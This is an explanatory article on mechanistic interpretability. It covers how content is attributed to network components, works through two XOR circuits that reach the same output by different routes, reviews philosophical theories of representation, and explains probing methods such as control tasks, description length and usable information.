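# Attributing content to parts of a neural network, and telling apart circuits that compute the same content by different routes

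## Components, contents and internal routes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer, so nobody has written down what any part of it is for. Researchers try to work this out afterwards, and claim, for instance, that a direction in a language model encodes whether a noun is plural, or that a small group of parts adds two numbers. Such claims attribute content to a part of the network without specifying the steps that produce it, and two networks can arrive at the same content by different steps.

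In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a mechanistic analysis to examine the network's internals and to support its claims by changing those internals and observing the effect. A correlation between an internal number and a word in the text does not establish that the number has any effect.

### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that part of a network produces on a given input. The network computes activations in layers, each of which takes its input from the layers before it. Current language models use a layout called the transformer. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. From there on every token position has its own running sum, the residual stream, to which each layer adds two terms:

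$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running sum after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other positions. It comes from several attention heads running in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every earlier position and adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term works on each position separately. It multiplies the numbers by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix. After the last layer, the model compares the sum at the final position with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

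Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have contributed so far. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory. The additive form lets a researcher isolate a single head's contribution, but it doesn't show which numbers in the sum to look at. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which makes the single entry, or neuron, a natural unit. The residual stream has no such preferred entries, and a piece of content may lie along any direction in it, meaning any weighted combination of its entries. Even in an MLP, neurons are often poor units. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both lipstick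 and wild boars.

We therefore use the word "component" loosely for anything to which researchers attribute content: a neuron, a direction or subspace of activations, an attention head, or a circuit. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) require only that a circuit contain at least one path from the inputs to the outputs.

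### A content claim about grammatical number

English verbs agree with their subjects, so a model that continues "The key next to the cabinets" should prefer "is" to "are", even though the nearest noun is plural. In the preprint *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) searched for the part of the activations that determines this choice in six language models, ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. Schiffman scored a model's preference for a plural verb by adding the logits of "are" and "were" and subtracting those of "is" and "was". The method then looks for directions along which the activations vary a good deal between prompts and to which the score is also sensitive. In the late layers of all six models, one direction far exceeded the rest on these criteria combined.

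Schiffman tested it by intervention, measuring how often a prompt with a plural subject gets a higher plural score than a prompt with a singular one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Deleting everything except this direction left the figure at 0.91 or higher. Removing the direction itself (ablation) lowered it to 0.25 or less, meaning the models gave the higher plural score to singular prompts more often than not. Reversing the sign of the activation along the direction lowered it to 0.10 or less. On the prompt about the key and the cabinets, this reversal cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

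In this claim the component is a direction in the residual stream, and its representational content (what its state is about) is "the subject is plural". The content seems broader than an instruction like "write 'are' here", because when Schiffman applied the intervention at every step while the models wrote longer passages, agreement also broke down for verbs that the original score did not cover, with results like "artificial intelligence have already made great strides". The interventions provide most of the evidence for the claim. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from activations, could have shown that grammatical number is readable from the late layers, but as Sawant and Krejčí point out, the presence of information does not explain how a model uses it.

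None of this describes how the grammatical number of "key" gets to the end of the sentence. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied that in Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. They first hypothesized that, in the prompt "The man I saw yesterday", the position of "man" carries a mark for "singular noun", probably straight from the embedding. At "yesterday", where the model must produce the next word, an attention head would give high weight to "man" because it is the subject, and copy the mark across. The head's output matrix would turn "singular noun" into something like "produce a singular verb", which would raise the logits of "is" and "does".

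They looked for such marks with sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries that rewrite an activation as a short list of features. Removing plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject had the opposite effect, but the corresponding singular features worked less well. They conclude that the model mostly marks the plural and represents the singular by the absence of a mark. This need not conflict with Schiffman's single direction, since the presence and absence of a mark also show up as two positions along a line. Some plural features on nouns had no effect on the verb. One attention feature in the fifth layer mattered only when other words separated the subject from the verb, so "the men" and "the men in the park" lead to the same plural verb by partly different steps.

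### Function, content and route

*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) distinguishes functions, algorithms and programs. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so there is only one function for sorting a list. Quicksort and mergesort are two algorithms that compute it, and many different programs can implement each one. Quicksort picks an element, puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and repeats this on both parts. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them in order. Given 3, 1, 4, 2, a quicksort that picks the first element passes through the groups (1, 2), 3, (4), while mergesort passes through (1, 3) and (2, 4). Both finish with 1, 2, 3, 4.

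We need the notion of content when we ask about a particular part of the machine. When either sorting program has finished, the first cell of the list holds the smallest element, so the cell has the same content in both programs even though they filled it by different steps. Halfway through, that cell may hold different elements in the two programs.

The same distinction applies to networks. Two circuits are extensionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for each input in the set. The internal route to a component is the sequence of intermediate steps by which the network computes the component's value from the input. Two components are content-equivalent if they carry the same content on every input considered and affect the output in the same way, even if their routes differ.

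How finely to divide a route into steps is partly a matter of choice. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation on programs captures the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm". For example, a program can carry out Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor by taking remainders by division or by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger, and people may reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the two programs disappears. The paper also describes chains of small, seemingly unimportant changes that lead from one algorithm to a quite different one. Yanofsky, who does propose such a relation, concedes that the choice is subjective.

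The argument is a good reason not to look for an absolute fact about whether two routes are the same. It is a weaker objection to specifying particular intermediate steps and checking whether both circuits contain them. For a circuit of four or five units, one can simply list the steps.

### Two circuits for exclusive or

Méloux and colleagues divide the explanation of a network into a "where", the circuit, and a "what", the algorithm that the circuit carries out. A mapping connects the two. For each variable of the algorithm, it assigns every pattern of activations in some group of neurons to one of the variable's values. For example, a neuron's activation of 0.93 might count as a 1. Their test case is XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. XOR is about the smallest function that a network cannot compute in a single layer. They counted 56 formulas for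 it of depth three or less, using AND, OR and negation.

In this worked example, Circuit 1 has the hidden units p = a OR b and q = a AND b, and outputs p AND NOT q. Circuit 2 has the hidden units r = a AND NOT b and s = b AND NOT a, and outputs r OR s.

| a | b | p | q | Output of Circuit 1 | r | s | Output of Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
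| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits are easy to build from the simplest kind of artificial neuron, which switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. In Circuit 1, p switches on when a + b reaches 1, q switches on when a + b reaches 2, and the output switches on when p − q reaches 1. In Circuit 2, r switches on when a − b reaches 1, s switches on when b − a reaches 1, and the output switches on when r + s reaches 1.

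The two output columns agree in all four rows, so the circuits are extensionally equivalent on binary inputs. But no hidden unit in one circuit has the same column as a hidden unit in the other. In Circuit 1, p means "at least one input is on" and q means "both are on", while in Circuit 2, r means "only a is on" and s means "only b is on". Circuit 1 is in the same hidden state for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Circuit 2 has different hidden states for those two inputs, but the same one for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

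Now suppose each circuit sits inside a larger network, and the later layers are identical and take input only from the circuit's output unit. The two output units then carry the same content, "exactly one of a and b is on", and have the same effects on everything after them. They are content-equivalent components with different routes. The hidden units that feed them are not content-equivalent, so in this example the difference in route between the output units is also a difference in content between smaller components. Whether a researcher finds a difference in route or in content therefore depends on where they draw the boundary of the component.

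### Why the route matters

The difference between the circuits would have little practical importance if they only ever received the four binary inputs and nobody changed them. But real networks receive inputs on which nobody has tested them. A model could get "The key is" and "The cabinets are" right by matching the verb to its subject or to the nearest noun. After "The key next to the cabinets", the first rule gives "is" and the second gives "are". Barez and colleagues make the general point that, of two models with identical input–output behaviour, one may rely on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on a brittle shortcut. The example also shows that content-equivalence depends on the inputs considered. A component for "the subject is plural" and a component for "the nearest noun is plural" take the same values on all the short sentences, but longer sentences reveal that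 their contents were always different.

The other reason is editing, because someone who deletes or retrains part of a network needs to know what other computations use it. By Solinsky and Pakhomov's account, removing the fifth-layer attention feature from Pythia-70M should disrupt agreement across intervening words but not affect "the men are". Barez and colleagues add that when developers keep updating a model after release, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

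Schiffman studied a small, well-controlled case relevant to merging, the practice of averaging two models' weights to try to combine the models. Three tiny transformers, trained from different random starts to predict the same four-state random process, all came close to the best possible accuracy, though their weights had almost nothing in common. Each used a three-dimensional subspace of its activations to do the task. The three subspaces lay nearly at right angles to one another, yet the coordinates inside them matched, with correlations near 0.99. Schiffman infers that averaging such models would produce weights that don't solve the task, which fits the trouble engineers have had with merging. Blass and colleagues would presumably decline to say whether these are different routes or one route written in different coordinates, and the distinction hardly matters for merging.

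*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses a related problem for whole models, "interpretive equivalence", which is detecting whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either. The problem can be stated more precisely for single components. Researchers support claims about content with a few measurements, including the accuracy of a probe, the damage done by an ablation, the effect of an interchange intervention (which copies a component's value from one input into the run on another), and the match between a circuit's outputs and the full network's. For two content-equivalent components, such as the output units of Circuit 1 and Circuit 2, the question is which of these measurements differ when applied to the components themselves, and which differ when applied to the steps that lead up to them.

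## What a state must do to count as a representation

Whether the output units of Circuit 1 and Circuit 2 have the same content depends on what gives a component content. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, mostly when discussing brains. Interpretability researchers borrow from their theories when they claim that part of a network represents something.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the content of a representation from its vehicle, the part of the system that carries the content, such as a direction in activation space. Researchers blur the two when they use "feature" both for a neuron or direction and for what it responds to, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. A theory of content has to explain why a given vehicle represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

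### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions for representation that many philosophers accept into tests for language models. Harding splits the network at the component in question. The upstream system turns an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the downstream system turns $h(s)$ into an output. A task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The pattern of activations across the task represents a property $Z$ if it carries information about $Z$, the system uses this information to perform the task, and a particular vector could at least in principle misrepresent $Z$.

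Grammatical number shows why all three conditions are there. Suppose researchers delete a component and verb agreement collapses. The network evidently needs the component, but the component might hold the same numbers on every input, as a constant offset that later layers rely on. Nobody would want to say that such a component represents "plural". Harding measures information with a standard quantity, mutual information:

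$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before observing the activation, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is one bit. The constant component removes none of this uncertainty, so it carries zero bits, while a component that perfectly separates singular from plural carries one. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so an accurate probe sets a lower bound on the information in the activation.

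It is easy to find information in a network that the network does not use, such as Solinsky and Pakhomov's plural features, which have no effect on the verb. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate the problem this poses for probing with Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes classified each square as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have recorded only the moves, and the probes might have learned the rules during training and used them to work out the board. The evidence against this is that when researchers changed the activations that the probes read as a square's colour, the model's predicted moves changed as well.

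Harding tests whether a network uses information about a property by reducing that information, leaving the vector otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. In her example, the language model BERT has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children ... at us", and prefers "waves" to "wave". If it relies on information about grammatical number, removing this information should make the two forms about equally probable. The test is hard to carry out exactly. Nobody knows how the downstream layers extract the information, so Harding requires the intervention to reduce what is available to every probe that could plausibly stand in for them. The vector may also carry information about which noun is the subject, and damaging this would disrupt agreement even if the model didn't use the information about number.

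Schiffman's sign reversal shows what the misrepresentation condition adds. Reversing an activation along one direction loses no information, because the reversal can be undone, and a probe trained on the reversed activations would do as well as before. Yet the reversal led to the wrong verb. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with glasses that flip the image. The wearer's visual system still carries as much information about where things are, but the wearer reaches left for an object on the right. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the downstream system, interacting with it in the usual way, to process an input as though the input had a property it lacks. For instance, BERT might mark "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it had represented "waltzes" as a verb.

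Harding describes her conditions as building blocks for a theory, although she allows that language researchers could treat them as a rough definition. Other philosophers have adjusted the list. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps conditions similar to information and use but finds the misrepresentation condition redundant for its purposes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four jointly sufficient conditions: a state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Yetman objects to theories that tie representation to successful behaviour, because someone who always aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map of Toronto, even though they will reliably get lost.

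### How much the word demands in different fields

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "representation" means. Baker and colleagues sort its uses into three levels. At Level 1, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a hidden layer represents the network's input and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that later stages could read, or both. Information can meet one of these conditions without the other. The retina's output contains the identity of an object, but it needs much more processing before a simple linear decoder could find it. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form even though texture doesn't help the rat find food. At Level 3, the system must use the state.

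Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. An engineer comparing ways to compress images may need only Level 1. But someone who explains a model's wrong verb by pointing to a component that represents "the subject is plural" is making a Level 3 claim, and a correlation supports only a Level 1 claim. Machine-learning papers often use "representation" as a synonym for an intermediate activation, so the word alone is a poor guide to which claim the evidence supports.

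### Information and the disjunction problem

Philosophers in the informational tradition try to explain content in terms of correlations. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Others require only that the state raise the probability. On Dretske's definition, no state can carry false information. To allow for error, he identified a state's content with the information it carried at the end of the period in which the subject learned it. After that, the state can occur even when its content is false.

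Correlation also faces what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives a version in which a brain state normally occurs when a person sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. We would like to say that the state represents a dog and that the person who sees the horse has made a mistake. But the correlations fit "a dog, or a horse in poor light" just as well, and if that is what the state represents, the person made no mistake. The state also correlates with the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina, so it is unclear which point in the causal chain it represents.

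Networks have the same problem. Suppose a component is active for plural subjects and sometimes for singular ones, like "The key next to the cabinets". It may represent "the subject is plural" and misfire on that sentence, or it may correctly represent "the subject is plural, or there is a plural noun beside the verb". Collecting more activations won't settle this, because one can always extend the second description to cover each new case. A probe won't either, since a researcher chose its labels and could have chosen labels that matched the longer description.

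Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence. A mule painted with stripes can set off someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped setting it off, painted mules would stop too, but zebras would still set it off if painted mules no longer did. To apply this to the component for number, researchers would have to show that it responds to the misleading sentences only because it responds to plural subjects. In principle, they could edit the upstream layers to remove one response and see whether the other disappears. The result would depend on how the network produces the two responses.

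### Functions and the history of selection

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection preserved hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. Teleosemantic theories apply this idea to content. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, or what it helps the system respond to, and an error occurs when something goes wrong with that function. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says these theories have an advantage in explaining error, but also the controversial consequence that an organism's history affects what it is thinking now.

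Teleosemanticists disagree about where to look for the function. Ruth Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. The chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains this with the example of one monkey calling and another responding. On Millikan's view, the responding monkey's behaviour determines what the call means, and the call is true when that behaviour would be appropriate to survival. Karen Neander starts from the producer. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. Neander takes the content to be "small, dark, moving". A consumer-based theory might prefer something like "food", because snapping at a small, dark, moving thing is only useful if the toad can eat it.

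The best-known objection to theories that require a history of natural selection is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate talks, plans and answers questions as Davidson would, but on these theories its states represent nothing, because natural selection had no part in producing it. Millikan replies that representation is a "real kind", a group whose members resemble one another for a good reason. Swampman resembles people by accident, so he can't serve as a counterexample. *What really lives in the swamp?* accepts this reply but uses the thought experiment as a kind of ablation study, to test whether the explanations that cognitive scientists actually give depend on history. The test is whether those explanations would work as well with the history removed.

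According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled representational content when he is created. Swampman's states acquire content once he begins to act, learn from feedback and develop stable patterns of success and failure. Functions can therefore come from learning and design as well as from evolution.

This makes it fairly easy to include neural networks, since training can serve as the selection process. In Goldstein and Levinstein's comparison, weight configurations survive training because they reduce the loss (the measure of prediction error), just as traits survive because they help an organism reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that mutations are random while training moves the weights directly towards lower loss. Both processes give the system something like a goal, and therefore a difference between pursuing that goal normally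 and abnormally.

Networks can also have swamp duplicates. Suppose someone generated random numbers and happened to get the exact weights of GPT-2 Small. The new network would give the same results as the original under every probe and intervention, yet on Shea's view its states would at first lack settled content. So if selection history matters, part of the evidence for a content claim is in the training records, and the usual measurements of the network would not detect it.

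What counts as an error is less clear for networks than for toads. Developers often train a language model in several stages with different objectives, and Harding also finds it unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as a source of function. She avoids the issue by stipulating the task, so content depends on which task is chosen. For example, a state that raises the probability of "are" after "The key next to the cabinets" is a mistake if the task is to write grammatically, but it may help the model predict text if human writers often put "are" there.

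Philosophers also disagree about which failures are misrepresentations. A network that learned the nearest-noun rule from short sentences would get the sentence about the key wrong, although every part worked as it did in training. Harding notes that followers of Neander usually don't count a failure as misrepresentation if the environment has changed and nothing has malfunctioned. They could say that the component correctly represents "the nearest noun is plural". Someone who took the task to be subject–verb agreement would call the same state false.

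### Role within the system

On conceptual role semantics, a state's content depends on its functional role within the system. For example, it is hard to say what a person's concept of "and" correlates with, but one can describe how they use it. They infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and they can infer each of those from "it is cold and wet". Harding reports that Piantadosi and Hill, and also Pavlick, consider the theory a natural approach to language models, which learn from text.

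A state's role inside the model may be enough for it to represent a property of the text, such as grammatical number, but seems less adequate for representing things in the world, such as cats. Some defenders of role-based accounts extend the role to include the state's connections with the world, and others add a separate account of reference. Pavlick does the latter, using a causal theory.

Structural theories also rely on relations between states, but require them to mirror the relations between the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which GPT-3, given only examples that matched names for reds with numerical colour codes, could then predict the codes for blues. They infer that the model's states preserve relations between colours. They concede that structure alone may not determine content, because different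 sets of things can have the same structure. This is most obvious for a component with only two values, whose structure fits singular and plural no better than it fits past and present tense.

Role theories also have difficulty with error. If a state's role includes everything that ever causes it and everything it ever causes, its mistakes are part of its role too, so the theory needs a standard for proper use. For a network, that standard might be the algorithm the network approximately carries out, as in causal abstraction.

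### Concepts, propositions and instructions

Researchers who agree on a theory of content may still disagree about what kind of content they are looking for. Williams and colleagues report David Chalmers's point that talk of "features" hides the difference between representing an object, property or relation (loosely, a concept) and representing a whole proposition. A proposition such as "the subject is plural" is true or false, which the concept "plural" on its own is not. When the mark for plural appears at the position of "cabinets", the position may supply the rest of the proposition, but whether and how models build propositions from smaller contents is an open question.

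Williams and colleagues add that the same proposition can be the object of different attitudes. Believing that the house is on fire differs from intending to set it on fire. The attention head in Solinsky and Pakhomov's first hypothesis would turn a description ("singular noun") into an instruction ("produce a singular verb"). Yetman limits his account to descriptive states. Schiffman's direction could be a description ("the subject is plural") or an instruction ("write a plural verb"). Reversing the direction should change the verb in either case, so the interventions don't show which it is.

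### Identical contents and different steps

None of these philosophers discusses a pair of components like the output units of Circuit 1 and Circuit 2, so we have to infer what each theory implies about these units from its account of what determines content.

Purely informational theories imply that the two units have the same content as long as the inputs are binary. Mutual information depends only on the property and the unit's values, and the two units have the same values in all four cases. Harding's three conditions give the same result because they don't refer to the steps inside the upstream system, and the downstream systems are identical, so any change to a unit's value has the same consequences in both networks. Yetman's conditions don't mention those steps either, and he quotes David Marr's remark that several algorithms can often carry out the same process with one fixed representation.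 On a consumer-based theory like Millikan's, the contents are also the same if training or design gave the two units the same function.

The other theories leave more room for the two circuits to differ in content. By the thresholds given earlier, Circuit 1's output unit switches on when $a+b$ is at least 1 and less than 2, and Circuit 2's when $a$ and $b$ differ by at least 1. For binary inputs, both rules amount to "exactly one input is on", but if $a$ and $b$ are both 0.6, only Circuit 1's unit switches on. A theory like Neander's could therefore assign the units different contents, something like "the total is about one" and "the inputs differ". But the claim would need support from the history of selection, and training on binary inputs alone would have rewarded both rules equally.

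Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory could also assign the two circuits different contents, and binary inputs are enough to show the difference. In Circuit 1, the responses to (0, 1) and (1, 0) both pass through the hidden unit p, so deleting p removes both. In Circuit 2, they pass through separate units, so deleting r removes the response to (1, 0) but preserves the response to (0, 1). A follower of Fodor could argue that the output unit represents a single property in Circuit 1 and the disjunction "only a or only b" in Circuit 2.

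For role theories, whether the two units have the same content depends on how much of the network belongs to the role. They have the same content if only the links to the network's inputs and outputs count, but different contents if the neighbouring hidden units count as well, because one unit follows from p and q and the other from r and s. A serious drawback of including the hidden units is that networks with different weights would hardly ever share a content, since they rarely share every intermediate step. The six models in which Schiffman found a direction for number might then represent six slightly different things.

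Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that content must somehow depend on how a system produces a state, how the state interacts with other representations and what behaviour results. In a later summary, he describes representations as internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in algorithms, in the service of a task. So the hidden units matter to content on his view, but perhaps only to their own. For example, p could represent "at least one input is on" and r "only a is on", while both output units represent "exactly one input is on". His general statements allow the output units to differ in content but don't require it.

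Components with the same content can still make different errors. If q fails and stays off, Circuit 1 wrongly gives 1 for the input (1, 1). If r fails and stays off, Circuit 2 wrongly gives 0 for (1, 0). On Harding's account, in both cases the output unit misrepresents whether exactly one input is on, but predicting which input will cause the error requires knowing the hidden units.

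## The view that content is what can be decoded

If content depends on what a state carries information about, as informational theories hold, the obvious way to find it is with a probe. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations must carry information about the property, because they are the probe's only access to the input. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that if a probe on a vision system almost always classifies pictures correctly as containing a cat or not, the system's activations probably represent the cat.

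The argument is most convincing for properties that a network has to work out from context. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the direct object of "greed can blind love". The word's embedding is the same in both sentences, so if a probe can reliably recover its grammatical role from a later layer's activations at "love", the network must have brought in information from the rest of the sentence. A defender of decoding can add that training would be unlikely to produce this result unless the information was useful. Probing also requires no change to the network, so researchers can survey many properties and layers quickly.

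### Training a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. Their data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences in which linguists have given every word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They ran the sentences through ELMo without changing its weights and recorded the activation vector $h$ at each word. They then trained a classifier on the vectors and tags from 39,832 sentences. The simplest was a linear probe:

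$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The linear probe scores each tag using the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$, which it learns in training, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probe chose the right tag 97.2% of the time on held-out sentences.

Such a figure should be compared with a baseline. In another experiment, on BERT, a probe for named entities (words in the names of people, places and so on) scored 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the score also depends on the choice of probe and probing data, not only on the network. A powerful probe with plenty of data might learn much of the task itself rather than read out what the network already represents.

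### Control tasks and selectivity

One way for a probe to do the work is to memorise words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that recognises the vector for "walk" and has learned to answer "verb", whatever role the word plays in the sentence. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

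$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes word identity easier to read, which helps with both tasks.

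Selectivity corrects for memorisation of words, but whether this always needs correcting is debatable. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also note that the control task removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, because it gives a word like "love" the same random tag every time. The ideal solution to the control task is a look-up table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising.

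*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity gave a misleading ranking. The paper's method, which treats probing as a prompting task for the language model, scored 74.48% on the control task. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe learns random labels without any help from the representations.

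### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) evaluates a probe by the number of bits needed to communicate the labels, rather than by its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. If the labels are regularly related to the activations, Alice can use a probe to compress the labels before sending them. Bob needs the same probe to recover the labels, so a more complicated probe adds bits to the total.

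In the online version, Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way up to the last block. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ block boundaries $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

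Here $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that needs few examples starts to compress early and gives a short code. The variational version charges for the probe directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Alice and Bob agree on a distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's weights before they see any labels, and training produces another distribution, $\beta$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are, and so how long a description of the trained probe has to be.

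On ELMo's first layer, an MLP with two hidden layers scored 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random tags. The online code lengths differed far more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. A code that ignored the activations would have taken about 5,200 kilobits. Description length therefore accounts for effort, since one of two equally accurate probes may need a much more complicated rule or many more examples. Voita and Titov found that the code lengths stayed stable across ten probe designs, but accuracy did not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the online code usually gives tighter estimates than the variational one.

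### Total and usable information

Pimentel and colleagues argue that none of these restrictions makes sense if the aim is to measure information. A probe $q$ has an expected loss of

$$H_q(Z \mid h) = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}_h\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right]$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true probabilities $p$. It is never negative, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of the mutual information $I(Z;h)$, however complicated the probe is. On this view, finding a property in the activations is the same as learning to work it out from them.

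Processing a sentence can't add to the information it carries about syntax. If BERT gives different activations to different sentences, which is a mild assumption, it doesn't lose any either, because one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the words themselves. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights, as long as it keeps sentences distinct. Total information is therefore a poor guide to what a network has computed.

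Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how much BERT adds to a simple baseline, fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about the tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 given the fastText vector, and to 0.23 given BERT's. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. They attributed the negative estimates to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data, and called for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

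Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. They restrict the decoder to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, for example all linear probes, and define

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](Z)\right]$$

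$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$$

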